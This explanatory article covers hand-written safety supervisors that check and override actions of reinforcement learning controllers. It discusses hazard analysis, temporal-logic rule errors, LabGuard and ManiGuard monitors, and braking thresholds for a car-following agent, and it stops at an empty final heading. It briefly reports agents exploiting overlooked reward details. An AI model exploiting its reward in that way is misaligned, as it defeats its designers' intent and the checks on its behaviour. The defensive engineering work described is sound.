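# Hand-written safety supervisors for reinforcement learning agents

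## What a safety supervisor does and where it sits

A safety supervisor is software that sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes on the safe ones, and blocks or replaces the rest. Engineers add supervisors to controllers whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. In a hand-written supervisor, people choose and code the conditions, thresholds and substitute actions. Control engineers call safety supervisors "run time assurance" or "safety filters".

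### Reinforcement learning and the rare disaster

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the agent (the learning program) observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's speed and distance to the nearest wall, and picks an action, such as accelerating or braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

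An agent has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not yet know, to find out which ones earn reward. Common exploration methods ignore danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, notes that standard methods either choose actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites work by Saunders and colleagues showing that a standard deep reinforcement learning agent makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff, though these do no harm in a video game.

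Subtracting reward for unsafe actions does not prevent accidents during training, because an agent learns from a penalty by incurring it. The agent may also accept a small risk of an accident in exchange for more reward. Suppose a shortcut past a wall earns one extra point and ends in a crash once in 10,000 passes. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, the expected penalty per pass is 0.1 points, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortcut every time and eventually crashes. A crash penalty of 100,000 points raises the expected penalty to 10 points per pass, which makes the detour worthwhile, provided the agent has a fair estimate of the crash probability. Estimating the probability of a one-in-10,000 event from experience takes several crashes.

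Large penalties can also spoil the learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated robot on a nine-by-nine grid with bombs and walls. With large penalties and no supervisor, the robot never reached the top score. It did reach that score with a supervisor, and also without a supervisor when the large penalties were removed. In their driving simulation, a car penalized for every crash was still crashing when the run ended. These are toy environments, and a longer run might have eliminated the remaining crashes, but the method does not guarantee that. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that whoever writes the reward may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, and that even with a correct reward, the trained policy can fail in states unlike those it was trained on.

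A good average score does not show that an agent is safe. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who drew starting positions at random would have needed more episodes than the whole of training for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions from different points in training, 36 never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

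Showing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/ε trials without a failure, because (1 − ε)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is near 3/ε. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles, or about 300 million for 95 per cent confidence, and would have to start again if it then retrained the policy.

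### The supervisor as a function

A supervisor leaves the policy alone and changes what reaches the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define it as a mapping from the current state and the desired action to the actual action. The mapping has to keep the system within its safety constraints and, so long as that holds, stay as close as possible to what the controller asked for. With *s* for the state and *a* for the proposed action, the simplest version has two cases:

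executed action = *a*, if *M*(*s*, *a*) = safe

executed action = *F*(*s*), if *M*(*s*, *a*) = unsafe

The monitor, *M*, detects a dangerous situation or action. The fallback, *F*, is the action or simpler controller that takes over when the monitor detects one. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), for example, the monitor predicts the next state under the proposed action and tests whether that state is safe.

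The two lines don't include the policy's inner workings, so engineers can examine *M* and *F* without understanding the neural network, and they need not re-examine them each time someone retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the method's main advantages, but they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

In the leading example, the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact. The system's fallback then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

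A supervisor also needs a rule for handing control back to the agent. The two-case function does this at the first time step when the monitor accepts the proposed action. That works for a single blocked command but may be too early for a recovery manoeuvre lasting several seconds. In that case, the supervisor has to store a mode that records which controller is in charge. The function then takes the state, the proposed action and the current mode, and returns the executed action and the next mode.

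The monitor must check where an action leads, because a state can break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall, traveling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it satisfies the constraint, but it cannot brake in time. The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which some sequence of actions can still avoid every forbidden state, whatever the environment does. A monitor that checks only whether the car has touched the wall will trigger the fallback too late to prevent the crash.

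Real monitors approximate the safe set and can make two kinds of error: a missed hazard, where the supervisor lets a dangerous action through, and a needless intervention, where it blocks or overrides a safe one. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require a monitor that may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. A hand-written monitor has no proof that it meets this requirement unless someone supplies one, so its author has to look for both errors.

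### Before the choice or after it

A supervisor can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Suppose a robot close to a wall can accelerate, hold speed or brake. A supervisor that acts before the choice lets the agent pick only "hold speed" or "brake". One that acts after the choice lets the agent pick any command, but if the agent picks "accelerate", the supervisor sends "brake" to the motors instead. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first method preemptive shielding and the second post-posed shielding. Other authors call them action masking and action replacement.

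A supervisor can give the agent a list of forbidden actions only if the learning algorithm accepts one as input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, says that several popular algorithms have versions that do, and that the list is hard to incorporate without such a version. An override needs no special support from the algorithm, and it also works on a finished policy that no longer learns.

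Listing the safe actions also takes more computation than overriding an unsafe one, because the supervisor must check every available action at every step instead of checking one action and keeping a fallback ready. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that when there is too little time to work out all the safe actions, a prepared failsafe controller is the only feasible replacement. For continuous actions such as steering angles and throttle settings, the list becomes a region of permitted values, which is harder to pass to a learning algorithm.

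Both placements need a fallback for states where no action qualifies as safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. The placement also affects how well the agent learns, because an override can break the link between the action the agent chose and the reward it receives.

### "Never" and "eventually"

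Supervisors mostly enforce safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, such as a drone colliding with another object. Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens, such as the drone reaching its destination. The formal difference is that a finite recording can show that the drone violated the safety property, but not that it violated the liveness property, because the drone might still arrive after the recording ends.

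Some requirements that sound like goals are therefore safety properties. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is one, because a 30-minute recording without an arrival is enough to show a violation. Another is the rule, from a water-tank example by Alshiekh and colleagues, that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

The distinction between safety and liveness (eventually reaching the goal) matters to anyone writing a supervisor because a machine that never moves satisfies many safety properties. A delivery robot whose fallback brakes and never releases will avoid hitting walls but won't deliver anything. Liveness is awkward to enforce directly because, whenever the supervisor intervenes, the agent might have reached the goal unaided a little later. Designers can instead forbid states from which the agent can't reach the goal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*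 gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before the end of its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this to route commands for cars. It checks whether a command leaves the remaining checkpoints reachable within the remaining budget, while most earlier driving supervisors checked for collisions and road boundaries. Such rules keep the goal reachable but don't make the agent pursue it.

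### Who supplies the conditions

A person writes the conditions under which a hand-written supervisor intervenes. For a computed supervisor, which the research literature calls a shield, a person states what must never happen and provides a model of the environment, and a program derives the conditions from them. The two kinds can look identical from outside and may even contain the same rule.

The water tank example shows what people write by hand and what the program works out. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in between one and two litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote down those facts and the requirement that the tank never overflow or run dry. Their program then produced a set of conditions, including a ban on opening the valve above 93 litres. An engineer could get the same number on paper, since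 three seconds at two litres per second adds six litres, which brings a tank at 93 litres to 99, just under the limit. The program saves little work with one tank, but it saves more when many requirements interact.

A computed supervisor still starts from a human specification, so mistakes in that specification or in the model also affect the supervisor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield can keep the agent out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot make a vision system recognise an obstacle or protect against a dangerous state that the model wrongly classifies as harmless.

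Some supervisors belong to neither kind. Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network on human-labelled examples to detect and override catastrophic actions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports that this prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. The network's conditions for overriding an action are in its weights, where nobody can read them as rules.

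### Where the idea came from

The oldest formal precursor is supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham set out in 1987 for systems such as production lines. Their supervisor watches a sequence of events and can disable some of them to keep the system within a specification. Some events cannot be disabled, and the supervisor cannot force any event to occur. In modern terms, it resembles the list of permitted actions more than the override.

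The override owes more to Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". It pairs a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, trusted one that takes over when safety is at risk. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program checks the result, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven method sorts the list instead.

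A supervisor for a physical machine often cannot check that a command is correct, but it can check whether the command leads to a state the simple controller can handle, and reject it if not. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex and whose secondary controller derives from control laws that had served the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. In the traditional design, as Mehmood et al. (2021) describe it, engineers must trust the simple controller and the switching logic but need not trust the complex controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* still treats this pattern as a common way to deploy learned controllers.

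In reinforcement learning, people were hard-coding such protections before they had a theory of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that real projects can often avoid dangerous exploration this way. In its example, a robot helicopter's program overrides the policy and spins the propellers to gain altitude whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. According to the paper, this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. It argues that an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could probably fail in too many ways for designers to code against each one. It adds that even for the helicopter, a more principled method should reduce the specialised engineering needed.

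The argument that hand-coding becomes impractical when hazards are many or unforeseen is based on examples, without a measurement of where that point lies. Handling many hazards takes a lot of work because each one needs a rule, a fallback and a check against the existing rules. More work does not help with unforeseen hazards, because nobody knows which rules to write.

Shields appeared at about the same time. Bloem and colleagues introduced them in 2015 for reactive systems that did not involve learning, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to learning agents in 2017. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a related method that uses a theorem prover and handles continuous motion. These methods reduce the engineer's work because a program derives the consequences of a specification, which the engineer would otherwise trace rule by rule. They help much less with unforeseen hazards.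 Under a shield, as under a hand-written rule, the agent can enter a state that neither the specification nor the model marks as dangerous or as leading to danger.

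## From a list of hazards to a written requirement

Engineers who write a supervisor by hand begin with a list of what could go wrong and turn each entry into a requirement precise enough for a program to check while the machine runs. They usually write the requirement first as a sentence, then as a condition on measured quantities and, where order or timing matters, finally as a formula in temporal logic. An error at any stage makes the supervisor consistently enforce the wrong rule.

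Reinforcement learning researchers tend to assume that the list of hazards is given. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues hand-coded five rules for an agent that crosses simulated rooms containing doors, light switches and water. They left systematic ways of finding such rules to future work, although safety engineers have had methods for this for decades.

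### Losses, hazards and unsafe commands

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose a household robot has to move a hinged jar of caustic soda from a table to a shelf. The analysis has four steps.

The analysts start by listing losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. In this case, they are an injury, damage to the kitchen and wasted contents. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. For example, caustic soda outside the jar is a hazard. A child's presence in the kitchen can turn a spill into an injury, but it doesn't count as a hazard because the robot's designers cannot control it.

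Next they draw the control structure, which shows who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The policy sends commands to the supervisor, which passes them to the arm's motors. Cameras and a sensor in the lid's hinge report back, and a person can stop the robot.

The analysts then take each command and ask how it could cause a hazard. STPA has four standard prompts, which for "lift the jar" give these answers:

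- The robot does not lift: the jar stays within a child's reach.
- The robot lifts: the lid is open and the powder spills.
- The robot lifts at the wrong moment: the lid is down but has not latched.
- The robot stops too soon or continues too long: the jar hits the shelf above.

Reversing an answer gives a draft rule, such as "the robot must not lift the jar while the lid is open".

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur. For example, the hinge sensor might report that the lid is closed when a spoon is holding it ajar. These explanations supply the assumptions that the finished requirement has to record.

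HAZOP, an older method from the chemical industry, is similar but applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities like flow and temperature. Both methods make the search orderly, but neither shows that the list is complete. If the analysts leave the robot's charging cable out of the drawing, none of the four prompts will lead them to it.

### Quantities the supervisor can measure

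"Open", "lifted" and "spilled" have to become tests on signals that the supervisor receives. A test of this kind, with a true or false answer, is a predicate. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote such predicates for a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks in which a robot arm handles crockery, jars, drawers and food. All of them are physical tests, and neither a language model nor a trained classifier takes part in the verdict:

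- An object counts as dropped when it sinks below a level 5 centimetres above the floor.
- A jar is upright while its vertical axis tilts by no more than 30 degrees. The limit is 15 degrees for a container of liquid.
- A container has spilled when it has lost more than 15 per cent of the simulated particles inside.
- A jar is open or closed according to the angle of its hinge.

Each definition settles cases that the everyday word leaves vague. A jar that falls off the table and lands upright on a chair is neither dropped nor tilted. Losing 14 per cent of the contents does not count as a spill, though such a loss may be tolerable for water but not for caustic soda. Someone who copies a predicate from another project has to check it against their own hazard.

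Exact values for all of these quantities are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. When Peng and colleagues moved some tasks to a physical arm, they had a human operator judge safety because the automatic monitor depends on the simulator's internal state. Across 12 matched settings, success rates in simulation and on the physical arm were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The scenes matched only approximately and the method of judging differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the predicates. Still, the gap is a reason to recheck every predicate on the sensors the real machine will carry.

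Some requirements exist only to keep the measurements reliable. In the grid world of Mallozzi and colleagues, the agent cannot see water in a dark room, so one of the five rules is that the light must be on before the agent enters. Darkness itself is harmless there, but the rule against stepping into water only works if the water is visible. The agent never drowned in their experiments, though they note that this result assumes perfect perception and correctly written rules.

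### One rule in three forms

One ManiGuard rule that fits the caustic soda example is to close the jar before lifting it. Its predicates are *on* (the table supports the jar) and *closed* (the hinge angle is small enough). The rule is clear enough to a person, but the values of these predicates at a single moment cannot show whether the jar was closed before it was lifted.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds that order. It describes a sequence of states using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. G *x* means that *x* holds in every state from now on, and F *x* means that it holds in at least one of them. *x* U *y*, the "strong until", means that *y* eventually holds and that *x* holds in every state before then. *x* W *y*, the "weak until", also allows *y* never to happen, as long as *x* then holds throughout. Peng and colleagues write the ordering part of their jar rule as *on*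 W *closed*, which means that the jar stays on the table until it is closed, and stays there if nobody closes it.

A program can turn this formula into a small state machine with three states: waiting, released and violated. It starts in "waiting" and checks the two predicates at every time step. If the lid is closed, it moves to "released". If the jar is open and off the table, it moves to "violated". It then stays in whichever state it reached. The ManiGuard monitors work this way, although they only record violations and don't block the robot.

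A translator can easily write U instead of W, since English uses "until" for both, or write the rule as a condition, "the jar is on the table or closed", and forget the G in front. In LTL, a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state. The table compares these versions on four sequences of events. The last column contains the version with the G, which is a stricter rule.

| What happens, starting with an open jar on the table | *on* W *closed* | *on* U *closed* | *on* or *closed* | G (*on* or *closed*) |
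|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches the jar | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| The robot lifts the open jar | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |
| The robot closes the jar, then lifts it | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The robot closes the jar, reopens it, then lifts it | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Peng and colleagues avoid the strong until for two reasons. A robot that stands still would break the rule, and the formula would include a liveness requirement, so a monitor could not determine when the violation occurred. However, their released files use the letter U for the weak until, so an engineer who copies a formula into another tool may get the strong until instead.

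Without the G, the formula does not work as a safety rule. The jar starts on the table, which satisfies the formula permanently, so the robot can then carry the open jar anywhere without violating it.

In the last row, the mistake is in the sentence rather than its translation. *on* W *closed* faithfully translates "close the jar before lifting it", but this lets the robot close the jar, open it again and lift it. The hazard was powder escaping from an open jar. A sentence that matches the hazard more closely is "an open jar must stay on the table", which becomes G (*on* or *closed*). A reviewer would miss this mistake by checking the formula only against its sentence, so they also have to check it against the hazard.

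Requirements with durations need a further extension. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time intervals to the operators and accepts numerical signals such as speed. Suppose the latch needs two seconds to settle after the lid closes. The rule G (*closes* → G[0,2] *on*) requires the jar to stay on the table for two seconds whenever the lid closes. The term *closes* is an event, the change from open to closed. If the rule used the state *closed* instead, it would require every closed jar to be on the table. Since another rule requires an open jar to stay on the table, the robot could never lift the jar.

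Templates can save authors some of this work. In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues examined 555 specifications and sorted them into eight patterns, each with a translation into logic. Mallozzi and colleagues use four: something never happens, something always holds, one thing comes before another, and one thing follows another. For each rule, the author picks a pattern, fills in the conditions and names the context where the rule applies.

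The scope of "always" (G) is easy to get wrong, as in their printed water rule, "near water → G (not stepping into water)". In standard LTL, this checks for nearby water only in the first state, so an agent that starts away from water may walk into a pool later. The intended formula puts G outside the implication: G (near water → not stepping into water). Their software behaves as intended because it switches each monitor on whenever its context arises, but someone who reimplemented the rule from the printed formula would get a supervisor that allows the agent to walk into the pool.

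### How often people get the formulas wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured errors among people with some training. They ran three rounds of tests with 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students from a later year of the course who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated short English statements into LTL and short formulas into English, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights.

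| Participants | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when putting a formula into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common writing error was leaving out an "always", as in the jar example. It occurred in 64 of the 398 formulas that participants wrote, and in at least one answer to each question in every round. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 mistook the strong until for the weak one.

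These rates probably overstate the errors in ordinary work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in a preliminary round, and they asked the students to check only the syntax of their formulas, although the students' course software could have tested the meaning. Some errors also came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it must change from off to on, and 18 of the students' answers were correct under an unintended reading. An engineer who receives a rule from a chemist or a driving instructor faces the same ambiguity and may not notice it.

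Reviewing a finished specification is harder than translating a short one, because the reviewer has to consider every behaviour the specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people could do this, most of them recruited from a volunteer pool open to the public. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether some of those plans would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they answered 45 per cent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications that the study drew from were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent on average.

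Participants leaned towards that answer. More than half of their answers about valid specifications were right, but fewer than half were right for specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Presenting the specifications as indented English text or as a decision tree instead of symbols did not significantly improve accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

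The participants were new to the game and had only brief training, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the percentages carry over to professional engineers. For a supervisor, the direction of the bias matters more than the percentages, because approving an invalid specification lets through the hazards it misses. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, where participants had more trouble spotting a sequence that broke a formula than one that satisfied it.

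An easy precaution is to ask authors and reviewers not only for a verdict but also for at least one sequence of events that the requirement must accept and one that it must reject. A program can then run the formula on both. Greenman and colleagues think that asking for such examples might have prevented some of the reading errors they saw, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a specification, but neither group tested the idea.

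### Translating laboratory rules by machine

A laboratory may have hundreds of written safety rules, far more than an engineer can comfortably code by hand. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model for part of the translation. Their example is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The model converts the sentence into a form with six fields:

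| Field | Entry for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block the action |

A conventional program then checks that the form is complete and names substances the program recognises. It uses the constraint type to select a check from a library and fills in the details from the other fields. While the robot works, the monitor runs without the language model. It looks up what each container holds and blocks any pour that would combine the two chemicals.

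People still write the original rules, the list of incompatible substances, the library of checks, and fixed limits such as 80 per cent of each joint's maximum speed. To train and test the translator, five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed forms for 203 rules and their paraphrases, 812 examples in all. Someone also has to deal with each form that the program rejects, because until then the robot runs without that rule.

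The translator is better at identifying which actions a rule covers than at stating the rule's condition. On rules from a type of source not seen in training, it scored 79.4 out of 100 for the actions covered, on a measure (F1) that penalises both missing and superfluous entries. Its condition matched the annotators' version exactly in only 23.1 per cent of cases, and it scored 36.7 per cent on a looser measure that gives credit for partial overlap. Yang and colleagues point out that the looser measure can miss equivalent wordings such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp".

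Monitors built from the machine translations still caught 41 of the 70 unsafe scenarios that Yang and colleagues replayed. In a test on unfamiliar sources, the translator's looser score for conditions fell from 87.5 to 20.4 per cent, but the share of hazards caught barely changed, from 58.6 to 58.2 per cent. They attribute this to the handwritten checks supplying most of the meaning once the system knows which actions to inspect. Monitors built from the human annotations caught 54 of the 70 and raised false alarms in four of 30 safe scenarios. Every version missed the remaining 16 unsafe scenarios because the library had no check for them. Tracking the heat of a reaction, for example, needed a type of check that nobody had written.

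The paper's headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent, with both figures coming from robots with monitors. The 39.5 per cent figure is for an early version of the translator without special training. Simple text-matching rules did better than that version, at 34.2 per cent. The fall therefore measures the benefit of a better translation, not how much safer a monitored robot is than an unmonitored one.

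Yang and colleagues also ran the monitors in a simulated laboratory, on an arm whose policy had learned by imitating demonstrations. The safety layer changed at most 0.5 per cent of the arm's commands. Average success rose in all 14 tasks, for example from 94.3 to 95.0 per cent for picking up an object and from 33.3 to 46.7 per cent for heating a liquid. The size of the heating gain is uncertain because success varied by about ten points between repetitions of that task. The safety layer itself counted the violations in these runs, so the count omits any hazard it could not recognise. In a separate pouring test designed to provoke accidents, the arm committed 0.6 violations per attempt with the full safety layer and 2.8 without it, according to a check after the run. The layer changed 3.2 per cent of commands in that test.

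These results support using a language model to draft requirements, with a person approving each one. The capture-the-flag participants did badly at this kind of review, though. A form with six labelled fields may be easier to judge than a formula, but Yang and colleagues report no test of whether reviewers notice a wrong entry.

### What the finished requirement records

A formula is only part of a requirement. Anyone who later replaces a sensor or investigates an accident also needs to know what the symbols mean and what the author assumed. The table shows a possible record for the jar, with invented values.

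| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Caustic soda outside the jar |
| Rule in prose | An open jar must stay on the table |
| Formula | G (*on* or *closed*) |
| When it applies | From the robot's first contact with the jar until it lets go |
| *closed* | Hinge angle below 2 degrees, from the hinge sensor |
| *on* | Gripper carries less than 0.5 newtons of the jar's weight, from the wrist force sensor |
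| If a reading is missing | Treat the jar as open and off the table |
| Assumptions | Nothing wedges the lid; the table is stable; the jar starts on the table |
| Must accept | Close, lift, place on shelf |
| Must reject | Close, reopen, lift |
| Exceptions | The laboratory's safety officer decides, in writing and with an end date |

Every number needs a unit, since a temperature limit of 80 means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The entry for when the rule applies keeps the monitor from recording other people's actions as the robot's violations, such as when someone opens the jar on the shelf the next day. Similarly, Peng and colleagues do not count a violation against the policy if the scene already broke the rule before the robot touched anything.

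The author must also decide which failures count as safety violations. In one group of ManiGuard tasks, the robot wipes a dirty pot and then pours food into it. The safety rule forbids touching or dropping the food, but wiping before pouring is part of the task's goal. A robot that pours food into a dirty pot therefore fails the task without breaking the safety rule. In a hospital kitchen, the author would probably want to count that as a safety violation.

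The record for each rule needs to name someone who may suspend it, because a sound rule can be wrong in a particular situation. If the table catches fire, the safest action may be to carry the open jar away, which the supervisor would block. The six fields in LabGuard include the severity and the response, but none is for a person who may suspend the rule. If the record names nobody, the decision falls to whoever is operating the robot, who may be unable to suspend one rule without switching off the whole supervisor.

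## Writing a rule and setting its thresholds: a car-following example

To turn a requirement such as "do not run into the car in front" into a program, someone must decide how close is too close and how hard to brake. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, made both decisions in a supervisor short enough to write out in full. It guards a learned driver whose task is to stay two seconds behind one other vehicle on a straight, single-lane highway in a simulator.

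The policy outputs 25 numbers a second, each between −1 and 1. Positive numbers are commands for the gas pedal and negative numbers are commands for the brake. The supervisor sets a minimum braking level, from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). The policy may brake harder than this minimum but not more gently.

### Two measures of closeness

The supervisor reads the gap to the lead car and the speeds of both cars, and computes two quantities from them:

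time headway = gap ÷ own speed

time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − lead speed)

Time headway is the time the car needs to reach the spot where the lead car is now. Regulators in several countries base recommended distances and fines on it, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021). Time to collision is the time until the cars touch if both keep their current speeds. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces this measure to Hayward's 1971 work.

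Neither measure is enough alone. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 15 metres apart. The gap is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite and a monitor that used only this measure would not detect any danger. The time headway is only 0.5 seconds, though, which shows that the car behind would have almost no time to respond if the lead car braked hard.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 60 metres from a stationary queue. Its time headway is 2.0 seconds, which would be comfortable in moving traffic. Its time to collision is also 2.0 seconds, which calls for braking. The two measures therefore need separate thresholds.

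Kuutti and colleagues describe time headway as making no assumption about what the lead car will do. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) instead interprets a short headway as a sign of risk because the lead car might stop instantly. On that view, a headway longer than the human reaction time of about one second leaves the driver some time to brake, but it may not be enough, because headway doesn't account for braking distance or the state of the road.

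A programmer who copies the two formulas has to handle the case where the lead car is faster. The closing speed is then negative, and so is the time to collision. A negative number is below every threshold, so the supervisor would brake fully while the lead car drove away. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) avoids this by defining time to collision only when the car behind is faster. In code, the value should be infinite in all other cases.

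A supervisor meant to prevent contact also needs to measure the gap from the lead car's rear bumper to the following car's front bumper. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) measures headway from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, which includes the length of the lead car. At 30 m/s, a five-metre car adds 0.17 seconds to the headway and makes the situation look safer than it is.

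### From seconds to braking

Each measure has its own schedule of minimum braking values. In the table, *H* is the time headway and *T* is the time to collision, both in seconds.

| Level of risk | Range of *H* | Minimum braking from *H* | Range of *T* | Minimum braking from *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | above 1.6 | 0 | above 2.5 | 0 |
| Raised | above 1.0, up to 1.6 | 1.0 − 0.5*H* | above 1.5, up to 2.5 | 1.25 − 0.5*T* |
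| High | above 0.5, up to 1.0 | 1.5 − *H* | above 1.0, up to 1.5 | 2.0 − *T* |
| Extreme | 0.5 or less | 1 | 1.0 or less | 1 |

The car then brakes at the largest of these: the minimum braking set by headway, the minimum set by time to collision, and the policy's own braking. The next table applies the schedules to four situations where the policy does not brake.

| Own speed | Lead speed | Gap | *H* | Minimum from *H* | *T* | Minimum from *T* | Braking applied |
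|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 40 m | 1.33 s | 0.33 | 4.0 s | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m | 0.67 s | 0.83 | 2.0 s | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 15 m | 0.50 s | 1.00 | infinite | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 60 m | 2.00 s | 0 | 2.0 s | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the policy had chosen a braking value of 0.5 in the first situation, the car would have braked at 0.5 and the supervisor would have changed nothing.

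Taking the largest value works because both rules apply the brakes. Neither can cancel the other, and an engineer can add a third braking rule without rechecking how the first two combine. The method does not suit hazards that require less braking, such as a lorry close behind.

The supervisor must also release the gas pedal when it brakes. An earlier version of the formula combined the two pedals in one signed number, with braking negative, and took the smaller of the policy's number and the supervisor's. If the code applied this formula literally, the car could never accelerate, because the supervisor's number is 0 even on an empty road, and the smaller of 0 and any positive number is 0. The code has to apply the comparison only when a rule demands some braking.

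The headway schedule has a jump, with a minimum of 0 at 1.61 seconds and 0.2 at 1.60 seconds. All the other boundaries join smoothly, including those in the time-to-collision schedule. If a policy kept the headway hovering around 1.6 seconds, the brake would therefore switch on and off, possibly several times a second.

The jump occurs because the line 1.0 − 0.5*H* reaches zero only at 2.0 seconds, the policy's target headway. Extending the line to that point would remove the jump, but the supervisor would then brake whenever the headway fell slightly below the target. A steeper line, from 0 at 1.6 seconds to 0.5 at 1.0 second, would also remove it, but braking would be gentler everywhere between those two headways. The paper does not discuss the jump, so it is unclear whether anyone intended it.

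In flowing traffic, the headway rule also almost always determines how hard the car brakes. It starts to act at a gap of 1.6 times the follower's speed, and the time-to-collision rule starts at 2.5 times the closing speed. The second distance is longer only when the lead car travels at less than 36 per cent of the follower's speed. Across the full schedules, the time-to-collision rule requires more braking than the headway rule only when the lead car travels at less than half the follower's speed.

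### Where the numbers came from

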